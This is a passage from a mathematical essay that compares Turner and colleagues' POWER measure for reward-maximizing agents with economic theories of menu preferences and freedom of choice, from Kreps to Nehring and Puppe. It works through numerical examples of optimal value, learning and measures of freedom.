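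With a lower γ, the journey does count. Suppose the agent has to spend one step in a waiting room before it can choose between two absorbing states. Every lottery on its menu then gives the waiting room with probability 1 − γ and one of the absorbing states with probability γ. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER before it enters the waiting room is

(1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3

This is about 0.58 if γ = 0.5 and 0.65 if γ = 0.9, compared with 2/3 once the agent is in the waiting room.

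### Policies that add nothing

Letting the agent randomize does not raise its POWER. A randomized policy only mixes the lotteries of ordinary policies, and adding mixtures to a menu does not make it more valuable to anyone with expected-utility tastes. Letting the policy depend on the agent's past does not raise POWER either because, by a standard theorem on finite decision processes, every reward function has an optimal policy that never randomizes and depends only on the current state.

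More generally, adding a lottery to a menu raises POWER only if the new lottery has a positive probability of being strictly better than every lottery already in the menu. Otherwise the menu dominates the new lottery in Kreps's sense. In the example with states a and b, alternating between them raises POWER if the agent could previously only stay in a. If it can already stay in either state, alternating doesn't raise POWER, because the better of a and b is always at least as good as any mixture.

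Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it is strictly best for at least one reward function at some discount rate, even if D gives that reward function no probability. Kreps's relation depends instead on the tastes that affect a person's ranking. The two notions of domination agree if D is spread widely enough. Turner and colleagues show that this is so if, for some interval of numbers, D does not rule out any way of assigning rewards from that interval to the states, because every non-dominated visit distribution is then strictly best with positive probability.

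When the reward distribution D is narrower, more policies add nothing to POWER. *Closure operators* (2022) gives the example of Bob, who is unsure whether he will like x or y best but always likes z least. He gains nothing from adding z to a menu that already includes x or y. Likewise, if D always gives state z the lowest reward, an agent that can already settle in x or y gains no POWER from being able to settle in z.

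Turner also worked out the lowest and highest possible POWER when rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. POWER is lowest, and equal to the mean reward, exactly when every policy leads to the same visit distribution. It is highest, and equal to the expected maximum reward across all states, when the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. With five states and uniform rewards, the limits are 1/2 and 5/6.

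### From a ranking back to a distribution of rewards

Conversely, suppose someone ranks all menus of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of states. If her ranking is monotone, continuous, independent and nontrivial, then she ranks the menus by average optimal value for some distribution of reward functions. This result is derived from the corrected 2007 theorem of Dekel and colleagues but is not part of it.

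By that theorem, the value of a menu x is

V(x) = ∫ max { β·r : β in x } μ(dr)

where each r is a list of utilities whose squares add up to 1, and μ gives these lists nonnegative weights. The total weight is finite, and it is positive because she is not indifferent among all menus. Dividing μ by its total gives a probability distribution D and leaves the ranking unchanged. Each list r can serve as a reward function, and its rewards lie between −1 and 1, so D meets the requirement that rewards be bounded.

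We still need a decision process that offers the menu x. If x is finite, we can construct one by adding a new starting state with reward 0 and one action for each lottery in x. Each action sends the agent to a state drawn from the corresponding lottery. The agent then stays in that state forever, so the lottery for the policy that takes this action is exactly the one in x. POWER at the starting state is V(x) divided by the total weight of μ. Average optimal value is γ/(1 − γ) times this, so for any fixed γ it ranks the menus in the same way. The result extends to infinite menus by continuity, because finite menus can approximate them arbitrarily closely.

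Conversely, every ranking of menus by this formula satisfies all the conditions, unless D only allows reward functions that treat all states alike. In that case, every menu ties and the ranking is trivial.

The theorem requires a ranking of all menus, but a single decision process has only one menu per state at each discount rate, which is too few to determine D. Suppose a process has three absorbing states, a, b and c, and for each nonempty set of them it has a state from which the agent can move to any member of the set. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4 for sets of one, two or three states, respectively. POWER has the same values if the rewards of a, b and c are instead always 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 in some order, with all six orders equally likely.

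A new action could raise POWER under one distribution but not the other. Suppose an agent that can already move to a or b can also move to a, b or c at random, each with probability 1/3. With the six orders, the random move is always worth 1/2 and the better of a and b is worth at least that, so the new action adds nothing. With independent uniform rewards, it raises POWER by 1/72, because c is sometimes so much better than a and b that the random move is worth more than either.

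Even a ranking of all menus would not fully determine D, because it cannot separate how likely a reward function is from how large its rewards are.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

Economists observe a ranking of menus and infer the possible tastes from it, while Turner and colleagues choose a distribution of reward functions and calculate POWER from it. POWER therefore always satisfies monotonicity, which people's rankings can violate. For example, Le Lec and Tarroux's subjects valued a menu less than its best item alone.

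Kreps's diner is unsure about her own future tastes, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model, the analyst is unsure what the agent's reward function will be, for example because designers have not yet settled the details. The agent knows its reward function and acts optimally for it, so it has no reason to value POWER as such.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is usually a mistake. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Every long-run outcome available after the second action is also available after the first, but for most reward functions the first is a detour. Similarly, a diner who knows she wants steak has no reason to cross town for a longer menu if the steakhouse next door serves the same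 steak.

Kreps published his formula four decades before Turner and colleagues published theirs. The two have the same form, but neither Turner and colleagues' paper nor Turner's dissertation cites Kreps, Koopmans, or Dekel and colleagues. Turner and colleagues base their measure on philosophical accounts of power, and the economic precedent they mention is turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

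### Comparing states with different futures

Suppose a left room leads only to an absorbing state a, while a right room leads to either of two absorbing states, b and c. Monotonicity does not apply, even though the right room has more options, because its menu does not include a. Likewise, Kreps's theory does not imply that a restaurant with chicken and pasta is better than one with only steak.

Turner and colleagues compare such states by relabeling them. If we swap the names of the two rooms and also swap a with b, the one future available from the left room becomes one of the two available from the right room. Their Proposition 6.6 applies to any two states s and s′ where swapping state names in pairs turns every non-dominated visit distribution of s′ into one that s offers. For every reward distribution D, among the distributions made by permuting which states get which rewards, at least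 as many give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give it strictly less.

For example, start with a reward function that gives a reward of 1 to a and 0 to the other four states. Permuting it can put the reward of 1 on any of the five states:

| State with reward 1 | POWER of left room | POWER of right room |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| left room | 0 | 0 |
| right room | 0 | 0 |

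The right room has more POWER in two cases, the left room has more in one, and they tie in the other two. The ties arise because POWER ignores the reward of the starting state and the agent cannot return to either room.

The proof pairs each permutation that favors s′ with a different one that favors s. The menu of s includes a copy of every lottery that matters at s′, with names swapped. Suppose s′ has more POWER than s under some distribution, and swap the rewards in the same way. Each copy is now worth what its original was worth before, so s has at least as much POWER as s′ had. Swapping twice restores the original names, so each original is also now worth what its copy was worth before. Therefore s′ now has no more POWER than s had, and the comparison is reversed.

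If rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution, so s has at least as much POWER as s′. With uniform rewards, the right room has a POWER of 2/3 and the left room 1/2. For other distributions, the proposition shows only that at least as many permutations give s more POWER as give s′ more. Turner and colleagues note that this count weights all permutations equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice. If a designer is known to reward the agent mainly for reaching a, the left room gives it more POWER, even though it leads to only one place.

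## What changes when tastes are learned gradually?

The formula for the expected best choice assumes that a person knows her taste completely before she chooses. Suppose a menu has two options whose utilities are independent and uniform from 0 to 1. If she learns both utilities before choosing, the menu is worth 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If she learns nothing, it is worth 1/2, the same as either option alone. If she learns her taste in time with probability q, it is worth

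q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 1/2 = 1/2 + q/6

The second option therefore adds q/6, all of it from information that arrives before the choice. If q = 0, a menu of two hundred such options would still be worth 1/2.

She may also learn only the first option's utility before choosing. She then takes that option if its utility is above 1/2 and otherwise takes the other. Each case occurs half the time, and her expected utility is 3/4 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so the menu is worth 5/8. Learning about one option thus gives her three quarters of the gain from learning about both.

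For any amount of information I that she has when she chooses, the value of a menu x is

v(x) = E[ max { E[U(z) | I] : z in x } ]

The inner average is over what she still doesn't know when she chooses, and the outer average is over what she might have learned by then. A menu is still valued by the best choice she expects to make from it, but she makes that choice using estimates of her tastes instead of fully known tastes. So the tastes a theorist recovers from her ranking of menus may only be estimates that she would revise after the meal.

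### Recovering what someone expects to learn

Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, showed how to infer from a person's ranking of menus what she expects to learn about the outside world. The options on each menu are acts, which here assign a utility between 0 and 1 to each state of the world. She picks a menu, may receive private news, picks an act from the menu, and then finds out the state.

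In their example, act f pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, g pays the reverse, and h pays 3/4 in both. If she thinks the states equally likely, the menus have these values:

| What she expects to learn before choosing | {h} | {f, g} | {f, g, h} |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| the state, with probability 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| the state, for certain | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

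If adding f and g to h is worth nothing to her, she expects no news strong enough to make her bet on a state. If adding h to f and g is worth nothing to her, she is sure that such news will come. If both additions are worth something, she thinks such news is possible but not certain.

Write b(ω) for the probability that a later belief b gives to state ω, and p(b) for the probability that she will hold that belief when she chooses. The value of a menu F is then

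V(F) = Σ_b p(b) · max { Σ_ω b(ω) · f(ω) : f in F }

Dillenberger and colleagues prove that a ranking has this form, with an integral if there are infinitely many beliefs, exactly when it satisfies six conditions. Five of them resemble the conditions for menus of lotteries, including independence and monotonicity. Under the sixth, *domination*, adding an act to a menu doesn't make the menu better if it already has an act whose payoff is at least as high in every state.

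The distribution p is unique. One can halve the probability of a taste and double its utilities without changing the ranking, but a belief can't be rescaled this way because its probabilities must add up to 1. This result depends on assuming that her news changes only what she believes about the world, not how much she enjoys a given outcome.

To prove the theorem, Dillenberger and colleagues turn acts into lotteries. They divide each payoff by the number of states, treat the results as probabilities, and assign the remaining probability to an artificial outcome. They then apply the corrected theorem for menus of lotteries. Domination ensures that the recovered utilities can serve as beliefs.

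One suggested use of the method is to detect insider trading. An employee receives company stock that she either may sell next month or must hold until after a public announcement. Stock that she may sell is a menu with two items, the stock and its market price. If she expects no news before the announcement, she gains nothing from being able to sell at a fair price. If she would give up pay to get the unrestricted stock, she expects private information. A regulator would have to allow for the premium that ordinary investors also pay for unrestricted stock, since unscheduled public news could arrive before the announcement.

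### Better information and the wish for flexibility

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is better than another for every expected-utility maximizer, whatever she has to decide, exactly when the beliefs it produces are a *mean-preserving spread* of those the other produces. A mean-preserving spread is more dispersed but has the same average. Someone with the better source could reproduce the other by adding noise to it.

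Dillenberger and colleagues say that Ann has *more preference for flexibility* than Beth if, whenever Beth likes a menu at least as much as committing to some act, Ann does too. They prove that this holds exactly when Ann expects to be better informed in Blackwell's sense.

The proof compares menus with single acts. If Ann has more preference for flexibility than Beth, they must rank single acts alike, so each act has the same value for both. Suppose some menu were worth less to Ann than to Beth. Then some act would have a value in between, and Beth would give it up for the menu but Ann would not, which contradicts the definition. So every menu is worth at least as much to Ann as to Beth, and by Blackwell's theorem Ann's information is at least as good.

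Ann would not necessarily pay more for every extra option. In the table, adding h to f and g is worth 0.25 to someone who will learn nothing and 0 to someone who will learn the state, because h, the safe act, is a substitute for information. Dillenberger and colleagues point out that if "more preference for flexibility" meant paying more for every addition to every menu, it could never hold between two people with different rankings.

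People who disagree about how likely the states are cannot be compared in this way. They can still be compared if each person's news depends only on the true state, so that she learns which group of states contains the true one. We can test whether two states are in the same group by offering her a choice between two menus. One lets her bet on either state after her news arrives, and the other has a single bet that pays in both. If she is indifferent, she expects to be able to tell the states apart. With ten states, at most 45 such questions are needed to identify all the groups.

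In *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022) use an observer who can also supply information. Suppose a person can bet on or against rain, and the observer offers to tell her before she chooses whether it will rain. If she places no value on the offer, she must already expect to know by the time she bets. Their model explains preference for flexibility by such hidden information, without any uncertainty about tastes.

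### When information has a price

So far, learning hasn't lowered her utility or depended on the menu. If she must give up utility to learn, options can be worth more together than separately, even though she will use only one. Suppose a test that reveals the state lowers her utility by 0.2, and consider the earlier acts f, g and h. With h alone she gets 0.75. Adding only f or only g doesn't help, because testing would give her 0.875 − 0.2 = 0.675. But with all three acts she takes the test and gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This violates ordinal submodularity, so no set of tastes can explain her ranking if learning doesn't lower her utility.

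*Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) characterizes a class of costs that excludes this case. In this class, the cost of information is an average, over the beliefs she might end up with, of a cost attached to each belief. Under one axiom, if two menus are each exactly as good as the options they share, their union is no better. Kreps's second condition is strictly stronger than this axiom. Another axiom requires every menu to have an "ignorance equivalent", an act that is as good as the whole menu and would not improve the menu if added to it. Replacing the menu with that act would leave her equally well off and save the cost of her research.

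*Scrutiny and Conservatism* describes Pennesi's 2026 model as evaluating how much informed choice improves on the act that looks best beforehand. Someone who commits to an act in advance gives up this improvement.

### Waiting for more news

Information can also arrive over several dates. Dillenberger and colleagues model this with *dated menus*, which specify the acts and the date by which the person must choose one. They add two conditions to the previous six. She never minds choosing later from the same menu, and she doesn't care about the date if the menu has only one act. Under these conditions, the distribution of her beliefs at each date is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution at any earlier date, and her ranking of dated menus determines the distribution for every date.

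Waiting often makes the menu worse. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 6, so investing now is worth 2. An investor will know the outcome by June with probability 1/2 and by December for certain, but investing will cost an extra 1 in June and 5 in December. She never has to invest.

| Date of decision | If she knows the outcome | If she doesn't | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | – | 2 | 2 |
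| June | 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| December | 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 | – | 2.5 |

If she has to fix the date in advance, she should pick June. If she expected no news by June, deciding then would be worth only 1, and she would do better to wait until December.

### Choosing a dish and the next menu

Kreps considered a person who, like the investor, will later choose once, but a diner chooses every week. Each of her options is a pair (c, y), where c is what she consumes this week and y is the menu she will choose from next week. A taste must therefore rank menus as well as dishes, and its ranking of menus must come from the tastes she expects to have later. In Kreps's model, different sets of tastes can represent the same ranking of menus, so we cannot use the tastes to check whether next week's ranking is the one she expects today.

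Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, solved this problem with a recursive formula. A later version by Krishna and Sadowski starts from the simplest case, in which each period brings a new taste that doesn't depend on earlier ones. Leaving out lotteries, the value of a menu is then

V(x) = Σₛ π(s) · max { u(c, s) + γ · V(y) : (c, y) in x }

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of today's menu in terms of the value of tomorrow's. The utility u(c, s) depends on the current taste s. γ is the discount rate, which economists call the discount factor.

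Suppose that each week a diner wants steak with probability 0.9 and chicken otherwise, and gets utility 1 from eating the dish she wants. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, having both dishes available every week is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and having only steak is worth 9. On a night when she wants steak, she must either eat steak and have only steak available from then on, or eat chicken and have both dishes available from then on. Steak gives her 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and chicken gives her 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she eats steak. If γ is 0.95, steak gives her 18.1 and chicken gives her 19, so she eats chicken, which she doesn't want that night, to keep both dishes available.

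In the 2010 version, a person's choices determine her discount rate, the probabilities of her tastes and their relative intensities. For example, no choice between ordinary menus could distinguish Ann, who expects to want steak with probability 0.9, from Beth, who expects to want it with probability 0.5. Suppose each is offered a slightly better menu next week if she orders steak tonight. Next week's menu is worth the same to her whatever her mood tonight, so it serves as a common unit of value, as the dollar did earlier. Ann is indifferent between this offer and a 90 percent chance of the better menu regardless of what she orders. Beth is indifferent when that chance is 50 percent.

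A similar comparison gives the discount rate. If a diner is indifferent between a 90 percent chance of an extra dish next week and getting the same dish for certain the week after, then γ = 0.9.

The value of next week's menu can't serve as a fixed yardstick if tonight's taste helps predict next week's, because a diner in the mood for steak would then also put more value on having steak next week. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (2014), the published version, allows tastes to persist through an observable state, such as the season, that follows a Markov process. Taste shocks are still temporary given the state. *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2016) lets the utilities themselves follow a Markov process and relates their correlation over time to the wish to put off commitments. The process and the discount rate are unique in that model too.

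Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki reach a related conclusion from observed choices over time. Under their rationality axioms, a Bellman equation links an agent's utilities across periods, and randomness can enter only through how she values immediate consumption.

In all these models, the diner has no control over what she learns. *Subjective Dynamic Information Constraints* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2016) lets an agent choose what to learn in every period, and learning now can make later learning easier or harder. For example, she may be too tired to study anything two periods in a row, or she may build up expertise that makes familiar questions easier to study. Such an agent may stay with familiar menus because she already knows how to choose well from them. An observer can still infer her utilities, beliefs and discount rate from her choices, as well as her constraints on learning,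 except for learning options that are never better than others she has.

### Starting from what she cannot yet compare

In *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, Kraus and Sagi (2002) derive the preference for flexibility instead of assuming it. They start from a person who cannot yet rank all of her future options. She can make some comparisons now, and her later ranking will preserve them whatever happens. If these comparisons satisfy independence, there is a set of expected-utility functions such that she now considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

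Kraus and Sagi then impose *time consistency*, which requires the decision maker to prefer menu f to menu g today if two conditions hold. For every lottery on g, f must have one that she already knows is at least as good, and this lottery must be clearly better in at least one case where she might have chosen the one from g. Today's value of a menu therefore rises with the best expected utility it offers under each utility function in the set, and under each mixture of those functions, apart from some special cases. She strictly prefers having two options to either one alone when she cannot yet say which is better. Danan interpreted postponed choices in the same way in experiments on indecision.

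This approach needs no probabilities over tastes. It also allows a wider range of later choices, because her eventual ranking need not match any single function in the set, or even follow expected utility. But it generally identifies much less than the Bellman equation of Krishna and Sadowski. An additive formula with unique weights requires a further independence condition on menus, while a weaker condition gives a formula that takes the worst case over several sets of weights.

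Time consistency is also more demanding than it looks. Kraus and Sagi consider someone who will want to see either a comic opera or a Shakespeare play, and who knows she will never be close to indifferent between them. Her menu has a ticket to each. They then add a lottery that gives her one ticket or the other with almost equal chances, plus a tiny chance of $10,000. She would never choose the lottery, because she will strongly prefer one of the tickets. Yet the lottery has value under the axiom, because the axiom counts every taste between the two extremes. Kraus and Sagi offer a weaker version that counts only the extreme tastes.

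### One reward function, learned late

The timing in average optimal value differs from that in all of these models. The agent has one reward function, which never changes, and knows it before the first move. Krishna and Sadowski's diner, by contrast, gets a new taste every period and knows only the current one.

The difference affects how costly it is to be locked in. Suppose an agent can move to state a or state b, with independent uniform rewards. If the rewards never change and the agent knows them, POWER is 2/3 whether or not it can switch later, because it would never want to. Now suppose instead that both rewards are redrawn at every step and the agent sees only the next ones before it moves. On the same scale, being able to switch freely is still worth 2/3. If the first move is final, the agent gets 2/3 on the first step and 1/2 on average afterwards, which is worth

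(1 − γ) · 2/3 + γ · 1/2

or about 0.52 if γ = 0.9.

An agent may also have a fixed taste that it discovers over time. In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) distinguishes this case, *gradual learning*, from tastes that change. For example, a student may find out during her first years at university which careers she would like. The two cases look the same in a single period of choices but differ over several, because the current estimates of someone learning about a fixed taste equal the average of her possible later estimates.

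Late learning can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose all rewards are independent and uniform from 0 to 1. From a *fork*, the agent moves directly to one of three absorbing states. From a *hall*, it can only move to a waiting room, and from there to one of two other absorbing states. With γ = 0.9, the values on the POWER scale are:

| When the agent learns its reward function | Fork | Hall |
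|---|---|---|
| before the first move | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| after the first move | 0.5 | 0.65 |

If the agent knows its rewards before its first move, it can choose the best of the three states at the fork, so the fork is better than the hall. If it learns them only after that move, it has to choose at the fork without knowing the rewards and can't change its choice, so three states are worth no more than one. The hall is worth 1/2 + γ/6 in both cases, because the agent has nothing to decide until it reaches the waiting room. The ranking therefore reverses for every γ. If the agent learns its rewards before the first move with probability q, and otherwise just after it, the fork is worth 1/2 + q/4. With γ = 0.9, the fork is better only if q is above 0.6.

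Adding an action still cannot lower the value of any state, but late learning gives the agent a new reason to care about its options. Unlike an agent that already knows its reward function, one that will learn it right after the first move should choose that move to maximize

Σ P(s′) · (average optimal value of s′)

where P(s′) is the probability that the move leads to state s′. With γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 6.5 in the waiting room and 5 in an absorbing state. If the agent could choose between them before it knew its rewards, it would enter the waiting room for the same reason that Kreps's diner books the restaurant with the longer menu.

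## Is the expected best choice a good measure of freedom or power?

Kreps's diner wants a longer menu because she expects to get a better meal from it. Some economists and philosophers think having a choice could matter even if she always ordered the same meal, because it makes her freer. They have proposed several ways to measure the freedom a menu gives, and the expected best choice is one of them.

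### Counting options

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu made the simplest proposal in 1990. They ranked menus by freedom of choice using three axioms:

1. Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which gives more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. For example, steak alone ties with pasta alone, so by the third axiom they still tie when chicken is added to both. Chicken alone ties with tofu alone, so they still tie when pasta is added to both. Steak and chicken therefore tie with tofu and pasta. And since chicken and pasta together beat chicken alone, adding steak to both shows that three dishes beat two.

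Amartya Sen objected that options of no value should not count. By the counting rule, three spoiled dishes give a diner as much freedom as three good ones. This problem comes from the first axiom, which implies that a person who has to eat spoiled fish is as free as one who has to eat her favorite meal. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, add that if every extra option is an improvement, a person cannot have any settled preferences. Someone who would always rather have steak than gruel gains nothing when a steakhouse starts to serve gruel.

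In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring the freedom a menu gives a person by the expected value of her best choice from it, given the preferences she might turn out to have. Under this measure, adding gruel to the menu increases her freedom slightly if she might occasionally want it most, and otherwise not at all.

### Independent tastes and duplicates

Counting options ranks menus in the same way as a special case of Arrow's measure. Suppose the utility of each option is an independent draw from the same distribution. A menu's value then depends only on how many options it has, and it rises with each added option because the highest of n + 1 draws is on average higher than the highest of n (unless every draw is the same number). With uniform draws from 0 to 1, the value is n/(n + 1), as in the earlier examples with absorbing states. Drawing utilities this way represents complete ignorance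 about which options are worth having, which Pattanaik and Xu's axioms also assume.

The two measures still rank gambles differently. A coin toss between a menu of one option and a menu of three gives two options on average, the same as a menu of two. But the expected best choice is worth (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625 for the coin toss and 0.667 for the menu of two.

Independence between options is a poor assumption when some of them are alike. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, ask whether adding some blue trains to Atlanta's transit system would make its modes of transport more diverse. By a simple count it would. If a traveler gets the same utility from a blue train as from any other in every mood, however, the best available utility never changes and the blue train is worth nothing to her. There are also cases in between. Suppose two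 options have the same utility with probability r, and otherwise independent ones, again uniform from 0 to 1. Together they are worth

1/2 + (1 − r)/6

so the second option adds 1/6 when the utilities are independent and nothing when they are perfectly correlated.

To deal with duplicates, Pattanaik and Xu later counted groups of similar options instead, which gives the diversity measure described earlier. If no two options are similar, this is the same as counting options. Bossert and colleagues set out the axioms behind the measure. Menus with only one option still tie, and adding an option to a menu of mutually similar ones improves it only if the new option is not similar to at least one of them. A further axiom specifies when merging menus preserves their ranking.

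The expected best choice gives the same order if the options can be sorted into classes so that two options are similar exactly when they are in the same class, and if utilities are identical within each class and independent between classes. It cannot give the same order in the earlier example, where x is similar to y and y to z, but x is not similar to z. If x and y are equally good in every mood, and so are y and z, then x and z must be equally good in every mood too, even though they are not similar.

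With graded distances the mismatch takes another form. Suppose three political parties stand at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Bossert and colleagues' rule removes the party closest to its neighbors, records its distance to the nearest one left, and repeats. The party at 1 goes first and contributes 1, and the other two are 3 apart, so the total is 4. The pair at 1 and 3 scores 2, and the pair at 0 and 1 scores 1. The party at 3 therefore adds 2 when the only other party is at 1, but it adds 3 when there is also a party at 0. Bossert and colleagues note that their rule coincides with Weitzman's, so this is an example of the violation of submodularity mentioned earlier. Adding the party at 0 cannot make the party at 3 more useful to a voter who will support only one party, though the rule may be a sensible way to describe a party system.

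### Whose preferences?

Arrow's measure requires a probability for each preference. Nehring and Puppe avoid probabilities by comparing a menu only with its own subsets. They assume Kreps's two conditions, monotonicity and ordinal submodularity. Kreps's theorem then implies that there is a set of preferences for which an added option has value exactly when it is the sole favorite under at least one of them.

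These may be any preferences that it would be reasonable or legitimate for the person to have, even if the probability that she has them is zero. A committed meat eater gets no flexibility from a vegetable curry on the menu, but she arguably gets some freedom from it, since a reasonable person could want the curry most. Without the probabilities, however, the theory no longer compares a menu of steak alone with a menu of chicken and pasta, because neither menu contains the other.

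Robert Sugden has asked whose preferences are relevant to measuring freedom. In 1982 he and Peter Jones argued that a choice is significant when a person reasonably acts against a preference she might reasonably have had. Which choices qualify depends largely on how broadly one interprets "reasonably". If the preferences of everyone in a large society are relevant, nearly every option is somebody's favorite, so nearly every addition to a menu increases freedom. If only the person's present preference is relevant, a menu is worth no more than its best option, and the other options add nothing to her freedom. A theorem about menus cannot determine how wide a range of preferences to include between these extremes.

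A ranking of menus can show that it matters whether we interpret the tastes behind it as legitimate or as probable. If preferring steak to chicken and preferring chicken to steak are both legitimate, a compromise between them seems legitimate too. Probable tastes need not include a compromise, since a diner may know that tonight she will strongly want one or the other. Suppose there are three dishes, a, b and c, and any two of them are as good as all three but better than one. Three tastes explain this ranking, each with utility 1 for two of the dishes and 0 for the third. Averaging the taste for a and b with the taste for a and c gives utilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which make a the sole favorite. If that compromise were relevant, removing a from the full menu would be a loss, but in this ranking b and c together are as good as all three.

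Nehring and Puppe prove that the relevant preferences can include all such compromises exactly when the ranking meets this condition: if removing either of two options alone would not lower a menu's ranking, removing both would not lower it either. They exempt pairs of options that are equally good under every preference. The condition distinguishes some rankings based on flexibility from rankings based on legitimate preferences.

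Nehring and Puppe also consider an apparent counterexample to ordinal submodularity. Someone who can be selfish or magnanimous chooses to be selfish, but she chooses to be magnanimous when she could also be petty. The option of being magnanimous therefore adds value only to the longer menu. Treating being magnanimous when she could have been petty as a separate option removes the counterexample. But they acknowledge that if the value of every option depended on what the person had turned down, the conditions would rule out little. This limits any measure of this kind, because people who value freedom for its own sake often care about what they turned down.

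### Power over which goals?

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed for agents in decision processes, also depends on which tastes count. They point out that a distribution concentrated on a reward for one state gives that state maximal POWER, even if it is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Suppose the reward is certain to be 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else. Then an agent that is already shut down has a POWER of 1, while an agent that can reach ninety-nine other terminal states but not shutdown has a POWER of 0.

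Turner and colleagues respond with the comparison over permuted distributions described earlier, which avoids having to choose one distribution. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we want to know what agents will do given the goals their designers actually choose, and that we cannot learn this from a result that assumes almost nothing about designers. He says that anyone who thinks choosing good goals is hard has to argue for that separately. This is a strong objection to using POWER to forecast what particular systems will do. It is weaker if the aim is to describe what a situation would allow an agent to achieve, whatever its goal, though that still requires specifying which goals to include.

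Drawing the rewards independently for each state has the same problem as the blue trains, even though it looks neutral. If an agent can move to either of two absorbing states, its POWER is 2/3 with uniform rewards. If the modeler instead describes one of them as two states, lamp on and lamp off, and the agent can pick either, its POWER rises to 3/4, though it has gained control only of a lamp. The modeler can prevent this by giving the two lamp states identical rewards, but that requires a judgment that nobody cares about the lamp.

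Even a measure that doesn't mention goals involves such judgments, because it treats every difference between outcomes as if it mattered. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 and Heitzig and Potham (2025) discuss in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. An agent that can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, so in this case the measure ranks situations by the number of outcomes. The lamp adds to empowerment just as it adds to POWER with independent rewards.

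### Goals that pay more

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have either of two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for reaching state a, and the other gives 100 for reaching state b. A position from which the agent can reach only a is worth 0.5, and one from which it can reach only b is worth 50. The second goal dominates the average because of the units its reward is measured in. This matters more because we can't tell from a ranking of menus how much of a taste's weight comes from its probability and how much from its intensity.

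An obvious remedy is to rescale every reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, which makes the two positions worth the same. But other ways of making goals comparable can rank positions differently. For example, with four states, one goal might be to reach a and the other to reach either b or c. If both goals have rewards of 0 and 1, and the second has probability 0.51, being able to reach b is worth 0.51, slightly more than the 0.49 for being able to reach a.

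One could instead scale the rewards so that their squared deviations from the mean add up to 1, much as Dekel and colleagues did with utilities. The difference between success and failure is then about 1.15 under the first goal and 1 under the second. It is now better to be able to reach state a, because 0.49 × 1.15 is about 0.57. This method gives more weight to goals that few states satisfy. One can defend either method, but neither follows from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

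### Why average at all?

A measure can respect inclusion without averaging over goals, as the minmax value does. The independence condition singles out the average, given the other conditions on rankings of menus of lotteries.

The earlier defense of independence, which compared tossing a coin before the diner orders with tossing it after, also works for power. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms an agent will enter, and the agent can plan for both. Improving what it can do in one room should improve its position overall, whatever is in the other room.

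The case against the expected best choice is that, as an average over possible goals, it doesn't guarantee each goal a chance. Suppose an agent can reach only a from one room and only b from another, and its goal might be either. The worst-case measure ranks a coin toss between the rooms above either room, as in the example of the diner with steak and chicken, because the toss gives each goal a chance. Someone drafting a constitution for citizens whose aims she doesn't know might well prefer the toss. A defender of the average will reply that once the coin has landed, one goal is hopeless anyway, so the toss gives no citizen a power that she keeps. Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on whether one wants to know how well agents with various goals will do overall or to ensure that every goal has a chance.

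### When others respond to your options

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps 10 if nobody robs her. If she can open the safe at night, a robber will come and threaten her, and she ends up with 2 if she opens it and 0 if she refuses. If a time lock stops her from opening it, the robber stays home and she keeps the 10, so she is better off with fewer options.

This doesn't contradict the proof that more options never lower POWER. That proof adds an action and leaves the rest of the process unchanged, but here the robber's behavior changes too. Her menu of final outcomes is {2, 0} without the lock and {10} with it, so neither menu contains the other. The theorem still holds, but it is less useful, because one has to predict how everyone else will react to a new ability to know whether it enlarges someone's menu. An analyst who only lists what a person can physically do may get even the direction of the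 change wrong.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for an AI system, which they call a robot. The robot is supposed to increase what people are able to achieve without guessing what they want. A goal is an event, such as ending up in a certain set of states, and V(g) is the probability that a person attains goal g if she tries to. Her power, in bits, is

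W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

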